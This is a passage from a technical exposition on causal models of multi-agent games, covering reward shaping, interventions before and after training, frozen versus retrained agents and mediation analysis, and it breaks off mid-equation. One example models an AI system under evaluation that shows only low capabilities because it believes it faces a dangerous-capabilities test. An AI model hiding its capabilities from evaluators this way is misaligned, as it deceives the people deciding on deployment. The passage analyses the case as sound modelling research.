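The pond game shows how much can depend on this choice. Suppose an authority wants to take 3 from A whenever A grabs alone in E1. It could impose a fine, which subtracts 3 from A's reward and leaves the harvest unchanged, or it could destroy three of A's four fish, which changes the dynamics.

| Choices | Harvests with the fine (A, B) | Harvests with lost fish (A, B) | Selfish A's reward, either way | Total harvest with the fine | Total harvest with lost fish |
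|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Only A grabs | 4, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Only B grabs | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both grab | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A selfish A has the same incentives in both versions. If B restrains itself with probability $p$, A expects 1 from grabbing and $3p$ from restraint, so it grabs if $p$ is below 1/3. A selfish B also has the same incentives in both, because its own catch never changes. B therefore always grabs, A's best response is to grab as well, and the expected number of grabbers is 2, as it was without the penalty. An observer could not tell from the behaviour of these two agents which version the authority had chosen.

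Now let B's reward be the total harvest. If A grabs, B compares the totals in the second and fourth rows. Under the fine, B gets 4 from restraint and 2 from grabbing, so it restrains itself. Under lost fish, B gets 1 from restraint and 2 from grabbing, so it grabs. B's best response to a grabbing A therefore depends on whether the penalty is a fine or lost fish, even though the authority takes the same amount from the same agent for the same act.

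The equilibria differ too. With no penalty, A grabs and B restrains itself, so there is one grabber. Under the fine, B restrains itself whatever A does, A's best response is to restrain itself too, and nobody grabs. When the penalty is lost fish, there are three equilibria: both agents restrain themselves, both grab, or each restrains itself with probability 1/3. The expected number of grabbers is 0, 2 or 4/3 respectively, so a penalty meant to discourage grabbing could increase it.

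The diagram shows why. The fine changes $\Theta_{U_A}$, which affects only A's reward. Losing fish changes $\Theta_H$, which affects both rewards because both depend on the harvest. Moving an incentive from one node to another is harmless only if nothing else depends on the node that changes.

"Nothing else" covers more than the co-player's reward. If the pond is fished over many rounds, destroying fish might also affect how many remain to breed. "Nothing else" also includes the outcome under study. If that outcome were the total harvest rather than the number of grabbers, lost fish could change it even if neither agent changed its policy.

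The arrow from $H$ to $U_B$ exists even when B is selfish and the two versions are interchangeable, so the five-node diagram is too coarse to separate the cases. Splitting the harvest into A's catch, $H_A$, and B's catch, $H_B$, solves this. B's reward has an arrow only from $H_B$ if B is selfish, but from both catches if B maximises the total. Under the relevance test of Hammond and colleagues, the path from the mechanism behind $H_A$ to B's reward is open only when B maximises the total.

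B's reward has to be defined exactly. If B maximised the sum of the two agents' rewards instead of the sum of their harvests, the fine would enter B's calculation too. B would then get 1 under either version by showing restraint when A grabs, and B would grab under both.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

So far, the incentive has stayed the same while its place in the diagram has changed. The reward function can also change without affecting which policies are best.

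The best-known case comes from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to try to speed up learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

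Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Riding towards the goal now earns a bonus and riding away costs one. Over a whole run the additions nearly cancel, because each later state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same weight:

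$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The starting state $s_0$ does not depend on the policy, so every policy's expected payoff shifts by the same amount and the best policies stay best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) stresses that this holds for any dynamics. The derivation requires bounded potentials and a discount factor below 1.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the claim that the bonuses around a loop must add up to zero. If every state has potential −10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the agent gets an extra 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 on every step, whether it circles or does something else. The discounted total is always 10.

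In a game that ends, the final state must have potential zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that there is no next step on which to subtract the last potential, so a nonzero final potential can change which policy is best. The fine in the pond game is therefore not a shaping reward, because it depends on the outcome of the only round and no later step subtracts it.

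Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If a bonus does not have the potential form, then for some combination of dynamics and original rewards, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it. Such a bonus may be harmless in some environments, but only the potential form is safe for someone who knows nothing about the environment.

For games, Devlin and Kudenko proved that shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. When the co-players' policies are held fixed, the sum above again shifts all of the agent's payoffs by the same constant, so its best responses stay the same. This applies to each agent separately, so the result holds however many agents receive shaping rewards. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same result and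 added the converse. Devlin and Kudenko's later paper, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012), covers potentials that change during learning. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that the guarantee extends to potentials that depend on time.

Potential-based reward shaping can change how agents behave even when it leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents on a small coordination game. The first agent could choose a safe route that gave each agent 9, or a risky one that gave each 10 if their next actions matched and −10 if they did not. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the risky route in 72% of runs. Potentials that favoured coordination raised this to 100%, while those that favoured mismatched actions lowered it to 0% and the agents settled on the safe route, which is also an equilibrium.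 The agents learned to mismatch consistently only when given a bonus that was not potential-based.

Shaping steered these agents by changing their early choices. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* had explained how this works for a single learner. Many learning methods keep a Q-value for each state and action, which estimates the future reward from taking that action there. A learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose Q-values start higher by each state's potential. If both choose actions by comparing the Q-values within a state, they behave identically. Devlin and Kudenko extended this result to several learners. A designer can therefore make the same change in the reward-function node or in the learning rule, by setting different initial Q-values.

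Doubling all rewards preserves the best policies, as shaping does. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the full set of such changes for single agents, which depends on how the agent chooses. For an optimal agent, two reward functions are equivalent if they make the same actions best in every state. Far fewer are equivalent for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Suppose a selfish A in E1 chooses this way, with odds of $e^{g}$ to 1 in favour of grabbing when grabbing gains it $g$. The gain is 1, so A grabs 73% of the time. Doubling its rewards raises this to 88%, although a best-responding A would grab every time in either case.

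Whether two reward functions are equivalent can also depend on the dynamics. Suppose A's reward is its own harvest, except that A gets 5 instead of 3 when it catches three fish and B catches none. That harvest never occurs in E1, so no amount of data from E1 could distinguish this reward function from the plain selfish one. In E2 it occurs when A grabs and B restrains itself. If B restrains itself with probability $p$, A's gain from grabbing in E2 becomes $5p + (1-p) - 4p = 1$, so A always grabs. A plain selfish A would restrain itself if it expected B to do so more than half the time.

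Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Wherever two environments' dynamics differ, one can set the expected rewards in the second environment to any values without changing any expected reward in the first. An experimenter who moved both versions of A from E1 to E2 might see only one of them change its behaviour, and wrongly conclude that two agents with the same objective had reacted differently to the new environment.

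### What a study has to declare

A study that compares the effects of environment and objective therefore has to state several choices that often stay implicit:

- whether "environment" means the dynamics alone or includes co-players, and if so whose environment it is
- which variables the reward functions take as inputs, such as harvests, actions or other agents' rewards
- whether the game can end at random, and whether each discount factor belongs to the task, an agent's objective or the learning rule
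- which reward functions it treats as the same, for what kind of agent and in which environments
- which outcome it measures, and whether that outcome depends directly on anything the study changes

To discourage shooting in Gathering, the experimenters could penalize the shooter one apple per shot. They could do this by subtracting a point from its reward or by freezing it just long enough to miss an apple. The shooter's loss may be the same either way, but freezing leaves the missed apple on the map, where the rival can take it, so it also changes the rival's incentives. A report that mentioned only "a penalty of one apple per shot" would omit information readers need to predict the result.

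### The objection that the boundary is only a convention

A sceptic may say that if an incentive can move between nodes, whether the environment or the objective shaped the agent's behaviour is a matter of bookkeeping. For a single agent in a fixed environment, this is largely right. No record of the agent's choices could show whether it discounts the future or expects the game to end, because both descriptions predict the same choices. The layout of the software doesn't settle the question either, since the program that simulates the world often computes the rewards too.

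The objection fails where something else depends on the altered node. If B maximises the total harvest, the fine leads to neither agent grabbing, while the lost fish may lead both to grab. Relabelling cannot remove that difference, because there are four fish on the bank in one version and one in the other. The choice between descriptions remains conventional only when they agree about every agent's incentives and about the outcome, as the fine and the lost fish do when both agents are selfish.

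That agreement depends on which changes the researcher considers. Two descriptions that match while B is selfish may no longer match once someone changes B's reward, and two reward functions that match in E1 may not match in E2. A researcher who plans to change only A's reward for grabbing alone can use either description of the penalty, but one who also plans to change B's reward has to find out whether A loses points or fish.

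## Changing a node before or after the agents learn

Suppose an authority decides to destroy A's fish rather than fine it. The effect still depends on when the penalty begins. A can adjust its policy if the penalty applies throughout training, but if it begins after training, A acts as before and ends up with fewer fish whenever it grabs alone. Hammond and colleagues call a change a pre-policy intervention if agents know about it before they choose their policies, and a post-policy intervention if it comes afterwards.

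### Two orders of calculation

To find the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then solves it. For a post-policy intervention, one solves the original game and then changes it, keeping the policies. Let $\theta$ be the values of the parameter nodes before the change, $\theta'$ their values afterwards, and $R(\theta)$ the set of rational outcomes under $\theta$. The expected value of an outcome $Y$ after the change is

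$$\text{pre-policy: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Y; \theta'] \text{ with } \pi' \in R(\theta') \qquad \text{post-policy: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y; \theta'] \text{ with } \pi \in R(\theta).$$

Both expressions use the changed game and differ only in the policies. In E1, two selfish agents, A and B, both grab. If we switch A to the team reward and A can adapt, it restrains itself while B still grabs, so the expected number of grabbers falls from 2 to 1. If A cannot adapt, it keeps grabbing and the number stays at 2, even though A's reward rises from 1 to 2 because it now includes B's fish.

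In the mechanised diagram, a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism node and can affect the policies through the arrows between mechanism nodes. A post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary node, and because no arrow runs from an ordinary node to a mechanism node, it cannot change the policies. Changing the pond's dynamics after training therefore means replacing the table at $H$ and leaving $\Theta_H$ unchanged.

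Whether a change is pre-policy or post-policy depends on what agents know when they choose their policies, not on the order in which they move. In the job market game, workers decide about university before the firm decides whom to hire. But if the firm chose its hiring rule without knowing about a change to the workers' education, that change is still post-policy for the firm.

### Retrained and frozen agents

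Learning agents rely on experience, so they can adapt only to changes that are in place while they learn. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise slides to the other side. Cheese worth 1 lies on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right is worth 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 on average, and choosing left is worth 0.3.

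Now an experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9. If this happens in every episode, the mouse learns to go left and gets 0.7 on average again. If it happens in a single episode after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse goes right as usual and its expected payoff is 0.3.

For trained agents, the pre-policy version of an experiment means training them under the change, and the post-policy version means freezing them first and then testing them under it. (How much further training counts as retraining depends on the learning rule.)

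Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone converted the heater into a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. On this view, how agents would behave under a different objective is a question about the training process, and testing a frozen policy cannot answer it.

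### The job market with and without warning

Suppose an outsider forces every worker in the job market game to attend university without the firm knowing. A job is worth 5 and attendance costs 1.5 on average, so if the firm hires graduates with probability $q$, the worker's expected utility is $5q - 1.5$.

The answer depends on which equilibrium the players were in. In some equilibria the firm hires every graduate, which gives 7/2, as calculated earlier. In others no worker goes to university, so the firm never meets a graduate and any value of $q$ is a best response. Hammond and colleagues give the answers as −3/2 and 7/2, the values for $q = 0$ and $q = 1$. Since $q$ can also lie in between, the possible answers range from −3/2 to 7/2.

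The pre-policy example is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament. The firm knows about the lottery, so it cannot infer a worker's temperament from a degree. On average, the firm gains 1/2 by hiring a random worker and loses 1/2 by rejecting one, so it hires everyone. The worker's expected utility is 5 − 1/2 × 1.5 = 17/4.

These examples differ in two ways: the lottery sends fewer people to university, and the firm knows about it. The outcomes for the two missing combinations can be calculated from the same payoffs.

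| Intervention | Firm does not know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Every worker attends | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Half attend by lottery | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

In the equilibrium worked through earlier, the firm hires every graduate and 4/5 of non-graduates. A secret lottery would give the worker 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 4 − 0.75 = 3.75, with no change in the firm's behaviour. Announcing the lottery adds 0.5, because the firm then adapts by hiring all the non-graduates too.

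It is also easy to choose the wrong baseline for a secret intervention. In a deterrence game in Vonk and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. In one equilibrium, it sends an explicit warning only when strong, and the adversary attacks only when the defender is weak. The defender gets 1 if there is no attack and −1 if it is attacked while weak, so its expected utility before any intervention is 0. Its expected utility is 1 when it is seen to send an explicit warning, but 0 when allies force it to send one regardless of strength. The allies have done no harm, because the correct baseline is the expected utility across both cases, which was already 0.

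### Why rewards and dynamics differ after training

For frozen agents in a Markov game with $T$ steps, the probability of any sequence of states and actions is

$$\Pr(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left[ \Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, d_t; \theta_S) \prod_i \pi_i(d_{i,t} \mid s_t) \right].$$

This is the joint distribution from the unrolled diagram, summed over all possible rewards. The reward factors sum to 1 and disappear. The formula contains the dynamics $\theta_S$ but no reward function, so a new reward function changes only the agents' scores. New dynamics can change how often the agents visit each state, and therefore how often they take each action.

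New dynamics do not always have this effect. In the one-round pond game, the agents observe nothing before they choose, so frozen agents from E1 would also both grab in E2.

Gathering is different because what the agents see depends on the supply of apples. Suppose trained agents fire on 50% of steps when they see few apples and on 10% when they see many (all numbers here are invented). On a barren map they see few apples 80% of the time, so their firing rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. On a richer map they see few apples 20% of the time, and the rate falls to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Their policy is the same on both maps. If the experimenters instead kept the barren map and scored the trained agents on their joint harvest, the rate would stay at 0.42.

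Suppose also that agents trained from scratch would fire at a rate of 0.05 on the richer map with selfish rewards, and 0.10 on the barren map with joint rewards. The fall from 0.42 would then be:

| Change | Frozen agents | Retrained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Richer map | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Joint reward | 0 | 0.32 |

When the agents are retrained after each change, the environment has a larger effect than the objective. Researchers might instead test the environment on frozen agents, because moving them to another map is easy, and retrain only to test the objective, because changing it has no effect on frozen agents. This would give 0.24 for the environment and 0.32 for the objective, suggesting that the objective matters more, because it leaves out everything the agents would have learned from the richer map.

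Freezing the agents in both cases would not make the comparison fair either. The formula then gives the joint reward an effect of zero in any game, so that result is not evidence that objectives are unimportant. Tests on frozen agents are useful for other questions, such as how agents a company has already deployed will act in a new environment.

The formula assumes that the agents' observations do not include rewards. If an agent sees its last reward before it acts, the diagram has an arrow from that reward to the next decision, and a new reward function can change what a frozen agent does. For example, a policy that repeats any action that earned at least 3 and otherwise switches would respond to a new reward function within a few steps. The same applies if an agent can see a co-player's rewards.

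Some methods train agents to accept a new objective after training. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) describes how to estimate the reward function from rewards observed at test time, so the agent can optimize it without retraining.

*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) studies agents whose trained policies are fixed. The researchers train a policy for simulated movement tasks on recorded data and freeze it. They then change the reward by giving new weights to forward movement, control and staying alive. Because the frozen policy cannot adapt, they construct a separate policy for deployment that takes the new weights into account while staying close to the old one. The reward change is a pre-policy intervention on the system as a whole because the complete rule from observations to actions could respond to it, even though the original network stayed frozen.

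### Changes that only some agents know about

Retraining is not all or nothing when there are several agents, because an experimenter can retrain one and freeze the others. Mishra and colleagues cover such cases by specifying which changes are visible to each agent, meaning that the agent has an opportunity to adapt to them. They build every intervention from four basic operations:

| Operation | Example in the pond game |
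|---|---|
| Fix an ordinary node or replace its table | Force B to restrain itself |
| Fix a mechanism node or replace its rationality relation | Switch the dynamics to E2 |
| Add an ordinary node | Install a camera that shows A what B chose |
| Remove an ordinary node | Take the camera away |

Combinations of these operations can provably produce any intervention on a causal game. The list is slightly longer than necessary, since replacing a node's table is equivalent to removing the node and adding it back with a new table.

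Changing an ordinary node can also change the arrows between mechanism nodes. If an outsider sends every worker to university, the workers' decision rule no longer determines who attends. The firm's best hiring rule then no longer depends on the workers' rule, so the arrow between the two rules disappears.

Different agents may know about different changes. In one of Mishra and colleagues' examples, a worker has another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, and the firm has new hiring quotas that it hasn't disclosed. No sequence of additions alone would show each side only its own change, so Mishra and colleagues allow changes to be undone. One can add the job offer, let the worker choose a policy, remove the offer, add the quotas and let the firm choose its policy, then restore the offer and calculate the outcome. They prove that such a sequence exists however knowledge of the changes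 is distributed among the agents.

Their algorithm for answering a question about a partly visible intervention works through the sequence in stages:

1. Apply the next batch of changes.
2. Find a rational outcome of the game as it now stands, choosing at random if there are several.
3. Fix the policies of the agents that will not see any later changes.
4. Repeat until no changes remain, then calculate the quantity of interest.

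The published pseudocode applies each batch after fixing the policies, but the worked examples require the order given here. An intervention is fully pre-policy for an agent that sees every change and fully post-policy for one that sees none. The calculation is intractable in general, so it is practical only for fairly small games.

In the pond game, suppose two selfish agents learn in E1 and the pond then changes to E2, but only A continues training. The algorithm first fixes B's policy, which is to grab. In E2 the best response to a grabbing partner is to grab, so the expected number of grabbers stays at 2. If both agents retrained, they might both restrain themselves, but an experimenter who retrained one agent at a time against a frozen partner would find that the environment had no effect.

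#### A promise that backfires

Mishra and colleagues also use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are years in prison with a minus sign. Alice and Bob get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Both defect in equilibrium, for a combined payoff of −4.

Now someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Bob still defects. In the game Alice thinks she is playing, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so she might choose either. If she cooperates half the time, the expected total payoff is 1/2 × (−5) + 1/2 × (−4) = −4.5. The promise has made the prisoners worse off on average, since their total is −4 when both defect. This is true even if the promise is genuine, because Bob never cooperates and so nobody collects the reward.

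This result depends heavily on how Alice chooses. If she cooperates with probability $c$, the total is $-4 - c$. Even with the promised reward, she never does better by cooperating. If Bob cooperates, she gets 0 either way, and if he defects, she gets −5 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. A cautious Alice would therefore defect, leaving the total at −4.

The order of events also matters. If the reward is real and hidden from Bob, the algorithm fixes Bob's policy before Alice chooses, and her only best response is to defect. The figure of −4.5 fits the case where Alice chooses first, believing Bob has heard the same promise, and someone then withdraws the promise.

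#### Announced and secret commitments

Announcing a change can also help the agent that makes it. In a game that Mishra and colleagues take from earlier work, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader always gets one more point from playing top than from playing bottom. The follower expects top and plays left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to bottom and announces this before the game, the follower switches to right and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead announces a commitment to play top two-thirds of the time and bottom one-third, the follower is indifferent between left and right, and the leader gets about 3.67 if the follower plays right.

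If the leader commits to bottom secretly, the follower keeps playing left and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but that is the payoff for playing top.) Committing to bottom directly lowers the leader's payoff by one point, so the leader gains overall only if the follower adapts.

### Agents with mistaken beliefs about the game

An agent can be mistaken about the game because it missed a change, but it can also be mistaken in ways that a list of recent changes wouldn't capture. Foxabbott and colleagues model such agents with an incomplete-information MAID, a collection of ordinary diagrams with one marked as correct. Each diagram gives every agent a probability distribution that represents its beliefs about which diagram in the collection is correct. Because the diagrams include these beliefs, the model also covers beliefs about beliefs.

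In one example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The AI demonstrates either high or low capabilities, and the human decides whether to deploy it. The human can see the true capabilities and is testing for honesty. The AI gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 if not. The human gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for not deploying.

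The AI believes this is a test for dangerous capabilities. It thinks that the human sees only the demonstration and wants to deploy systems with low capabilities, and that the human knows it thinks so. It therefore always demonstrates low capabilities. The human deploys it when its capabilities really are low and rejects it otherwise, so the AI receives an average of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, when it would have received 1 by being honest. Its behaviour is sensible in the game it believes it is playing, but this pair of policies is not an equilibrium of either game.

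One can define a Nash equilibrium for the whole collection of diagrams by requiring each agent to choose a best response given its own beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues object that this allows strange expectations. The human is certain that the test is about honesty, so anything the human does in the imagined capabilities test counts as a best response, even acting at random. The AI, which believes that the capabilities test is real, would then have to expect the human to act at random for no reason.

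Their alternative assumes that chains of beliefs about beliefs end somewhere. In the example, the deepest belief is that the human expects an honest demonstration. Given this, a human in the capabilities test would deploy only systems that demonstrate low capabilities. The AI responds by always demonstrating low capabilities, and the real human, who can predict this, deploys the AI only when the demonstration is true. Each agent's policy is now a best response to what that agent expects the other to do. However, the modeller has to supply the deepest belief, and a different one could lead to different behaviour.

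Vonk and colleagues describe a related model, the causal Bayesian game, for agents that are unsure which causal graph is correct. The agents agree on the list of possible graphs but hold private beliefs about how likely each one is. The model excludes games in which one agent's decision directly affects another's, so it would not fit the evaluation example, where the human reacts to the AI's demonstration.

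A frozen agent can look much like a mistaken one. If B learned to grab in E1 and the pond then changed to E2, B would behave as though it still believed it was in E1. When told of the change, a mistaken agent can choose again, but a frozen one cannot use the information unless training prepared it to. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore assign no beliefs to an agent whose policy is fixed, and treat it as a part of the environment that cannot adapt.

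## Swapping a reward while the other agents are held fixed

When an experimenter changes A's reward function and lets both agents adapt, the number of grabbers can change both because A has a new objective and because B responds to A's new policy. Freezing B's policy while A retrains separates these two effects. Statisticians call this mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a third variable, the mediator. In the pond game, the cause is A's reward function, the mediator is B's policy, and the outcome is the expected number of agents who grab.

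Robins and Greenland laid the foundations in epidemiology in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates their question with an example: what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks comes through a pathway that does not involve high blood pressure? Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) adopted their definition under a new name and applied it to causal graphs.

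### Four effects of one swap

Keep the pond in E2, and let $s$ be the selfish reward and $t$ the team reward. Three quantities are enough for all the definitions:

- $Y(r)$ is the expected number of grabbers once both agents have adapted to A having reward function $r$.
- $\pi_B(r)$ is B's policy in that outcome.
- $Y(r, \pi)$ is the expected number of grabbers if the experimenter fixes B's policy at $\pi$ and only A adapts.

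Pearl's four effects of the swap from $s$ to $t$ are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(t) - Y(s) \\
\text{controlled direct effect at } \pi &= Y(t, \pi) - Y(s, \pi) \\
\text{natural direct effect} &= Y(t, \pi_B(s)) - Y(s) \\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= Y(s, \pi_B(t)) - Y(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

The total effect measures the result of the swap when all agents can adapt. The controlled direct effect holds B at a policy $\pi$ chosen by the experimenter, while the natural direct effect holds B at the policy it would have had without the swap. The natural indirect effect keeps A's original reward and gives B the policy it would have had after the swap. With more than two agents, $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the co-players.

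Calculating the effects requires the number of grabbers for each pairing of A's reward function with a fixed policy of B. In E2, a selfish A does what it expects B to do, and an A with the team reward always restrains itself.

| A's reward | B always grabs | B always restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |
| Team | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two selfish agents are in the equilibrium where both grab, so $Y(s) = 2$. After the swap, A restrains itself. B now gets 4 from restraint and 3 from grabbing, so it restrains itself too and $Y(t) = 0$. The total effect is −2.

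If the experimenter holds B at grabbing, the swap changes only A's choice and the controlled direct effect is 1 − 2 = −1. If the experimenter holds B at restraint, A restrains itself under either reward and the effect is 0 − 0 = 0. The natural direct effect is −1, because B grabbed before the swap.

For the natural indirect effect, A keeps its selfish reward and B switches to restraint. A can adapt, and its best response to a restrained partner is restraint, so neither agent grabs and the effect is 0 − 2 = −2.

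The natural direct and indirect effects add up to −3, although the total effect is −2, because the sum counts A's change of behaviour twice. Either the team reward or a partner that restrains itself is enough alone to make A stop grabbing.

### How the effects fit together

Pearl's identity gives the correct relationship. Adding and subtracting $Y(t, \pi_B(s))$ in the total effect gives

$$Y(t) - Y(s) = \left[Y(t, \pi_B(s)) - Y(s)\right] - \left[Y(t, \pi_B(s)) - Y(t)\right].$$

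The first bracket is the natural direct effect. The second is the natural indirect effect of the reverse swap, from team to selfish. Here A keeps the team reward, but B switches from the policy it has when A has that reward to the one it would have if A were selfish. In the pond game, the number of grabbers then rises from 0 to 1, so the identity is −2 = −1 − 1.

A second version subtracts the natural direct effect of the reverse swap from the indirect effect. Turning A from team to selfish changes nothing if B stays at restraint, so −2 = −2 − 0.

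Some researchers define the direct and indirect effects so that they always sum to the total effect. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, measure the indirect effect after the cause has taken its new value. In the pond game, A already has the team reward when B switches from grabbing to restraint, which removes one grabber. The total effect of −2 is then −1 direct and −1 indirect. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, instead measure the indirect effect under the old value of the cause and the direct effect with the mediator at its new value, which gives 0 direct and −2 indirect.

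Half of the effect therefore passes through B under the first convention and all of it under the second, even though the agents and the four numbers are the same. A reader told that "half the effect of the reward came through the co-player" needs to know which convention the writer used.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018), following earlier work by VanderWeele, splits the total effect into a direct effect and an indirect effect, both measured from the old starting point, and an interaction term for the remainder. In the pond game these are −1, −2 and +1, where the +1 corrects for counting A's restraint twice.

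E1 needs no correction. The total effect is −1, as before, the direct effect is −1 whatever policy the experimenter fixes for B, and the indirect effect is 0.

### What each effect cuts, and what the cycle changes

In the mechanised diagram, swapping A's reward affects B only along the path $\Theta_{U_A} \to \Pi_A \to \Pi_B$. Even the "direct" effect depends on A's policy, because a reward function can affect behaviour only by changing what some agent does.

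| Effect | Change the experimenter makes | Arrows affected |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Swap A's reward | None cut |
| Controlled direct | Swap A's reward, with B at a stated policy | All arrows into $\Pi_B$ cut |
| Natural direct | Swap A's reward, with B at its old policy | $\Pi_A \to \Pi_B$ carries no change |
| Natural indirect | Give B its new policy | $\Theta_{U_A} \to \Pi_A$ carries no change |

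Measuring the total effect doesn't require cutting any arrows, because none lead into a reward-function node. For the natural effects, Ogburn and VanderWeele speak of deactivating an arrow, meaning that the value passed along it is the same in both halves of the comparison. In practice, measuring the natural direct effect also requires the experimenter to fix B's policy, which cuts every arrow into $\Pi_B$. The controlled effect differs in how the experimenter chooses that policy.

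The experimenter leaves $\Pi_B \to \Pi_A$ in place in all four cases, so A always responds to B's actual policy. This arrow closes the cycle between the two policies in the pond game. The smoking example has no such cycle, because blood pressure depends on smoking but the decision to give up does not depend on the resulting blood pressure.

The cycle alone explains why the direct and indirect effects in E2 do not sum to the total effect. The outcome is the probability that A grabs plus the probability that B grabs, so it contains no interaction between the two agents. If A could not respond to B's policy, moving B to restraint would remove one grabber and leave A grabbing. The direct and indirect effects would each be −1 and would sum to the total. In E1, where the arrow has no effect, they do sum to the total.

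Computing the total effect requires following the swap's effects from A to B and back, because B's response may change A's policy again. Fixing B's policy breaks this cycle, so the direct effects are easier to compute than the total effect.

Pearl's identity still holds with the cycle because it is only algebra, but a less visible assumption may fail. When Steen and Vansteelandt decompose a total effect, they assume that $Y(r, \pi_B(r)) = Y(r)$, meaning that fixing the mediator at the value it already has changes nothing. This is true when both agents grab, because grabbing is A's only best response to a partner that grabs. But E2 also has an equilibrium in which each agent grabs half the time, with one grabber on average. If the experimenter fixes B's policy there, every policy is a best response for A. The expected number of grabbers could then be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, so fixing B's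 policy could by itself appear to have an effect.

### Fixing a policy and fixing an action

Holding B's policy at restraint is a different intervention from making B restrain itself. Suppose two selfish agents both grab in E2. Forcing B to restrain itself after the policies are settled leaves A still grabbing, so the number of grabbers falls by 1. If B's policy is fixed at restraint before A chooses its own, A restrains itself too and the number falls by 2. Hammond and colleagues note that earlier work treated changing a variable's table and changing its mechanism node as the same thing. That is essentially right for a single agent that remembers enough of what it has seen and done, but it can be badly wrong in a game.

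A second difference appears when agents can observe each other. Suppose B sees A's choice before acting, and its policy is to copy that choice. With that policy fixed, a selfish A gets 4 from restraint and 1 from grabbing, so it restrains itself, as it would with the team reward, and the controlled direct effect of the swap is 0. If the experimenter instead announces that B will grab regardless of what A does, a selfish A grabs, an A with the team reward doesn't, and the effect is −1.

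In Gathering, a co-player whose policy is fixed still reacts to what it sees but no longer learns. If its actions are fixed instead, it replays a recorded sequence and fires its beam at the same moments even if nobody is in front of it. Measuring the controlled effect of a reward swap normally requires fixing the policy. The effects of single actions concern the ordinary nodes and need separate definitions.

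The announced commitments that Mishra and colleagues study also fix a policy node. If B publicly committed to restraint in E2, A would follow and B's catch would rise from 1 to 4. When designing rules for agents, Mishra and colleagues prefer to remove the arrow between two policies by changing ordinary nodes, because this leaves the agent whose policy is the target free to choose.

That method is less suited to measuring a direct effect. In the pond game, A's policy is relevant to B's through the path $\Pi_A \to D_A \to H \to U_B$, and changing any of the last three nodes can break that path. But changing $D_A$ would remove the choice under study, changing $H$ would alter the environment, and changing $U_B$ would alter B's objective. Fixing $\Pi_B$ stops B from responding and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

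### The same effects for a change in dynamics

To define the effects of moving the pond from E1 to E2, keep the reward functions fixed and put the dynamics where A's reward function was. With $Y(e)$, $\pi_B(e)$ and $Y(e, \pi)$ defined as before,

$$
\begin{aligned}
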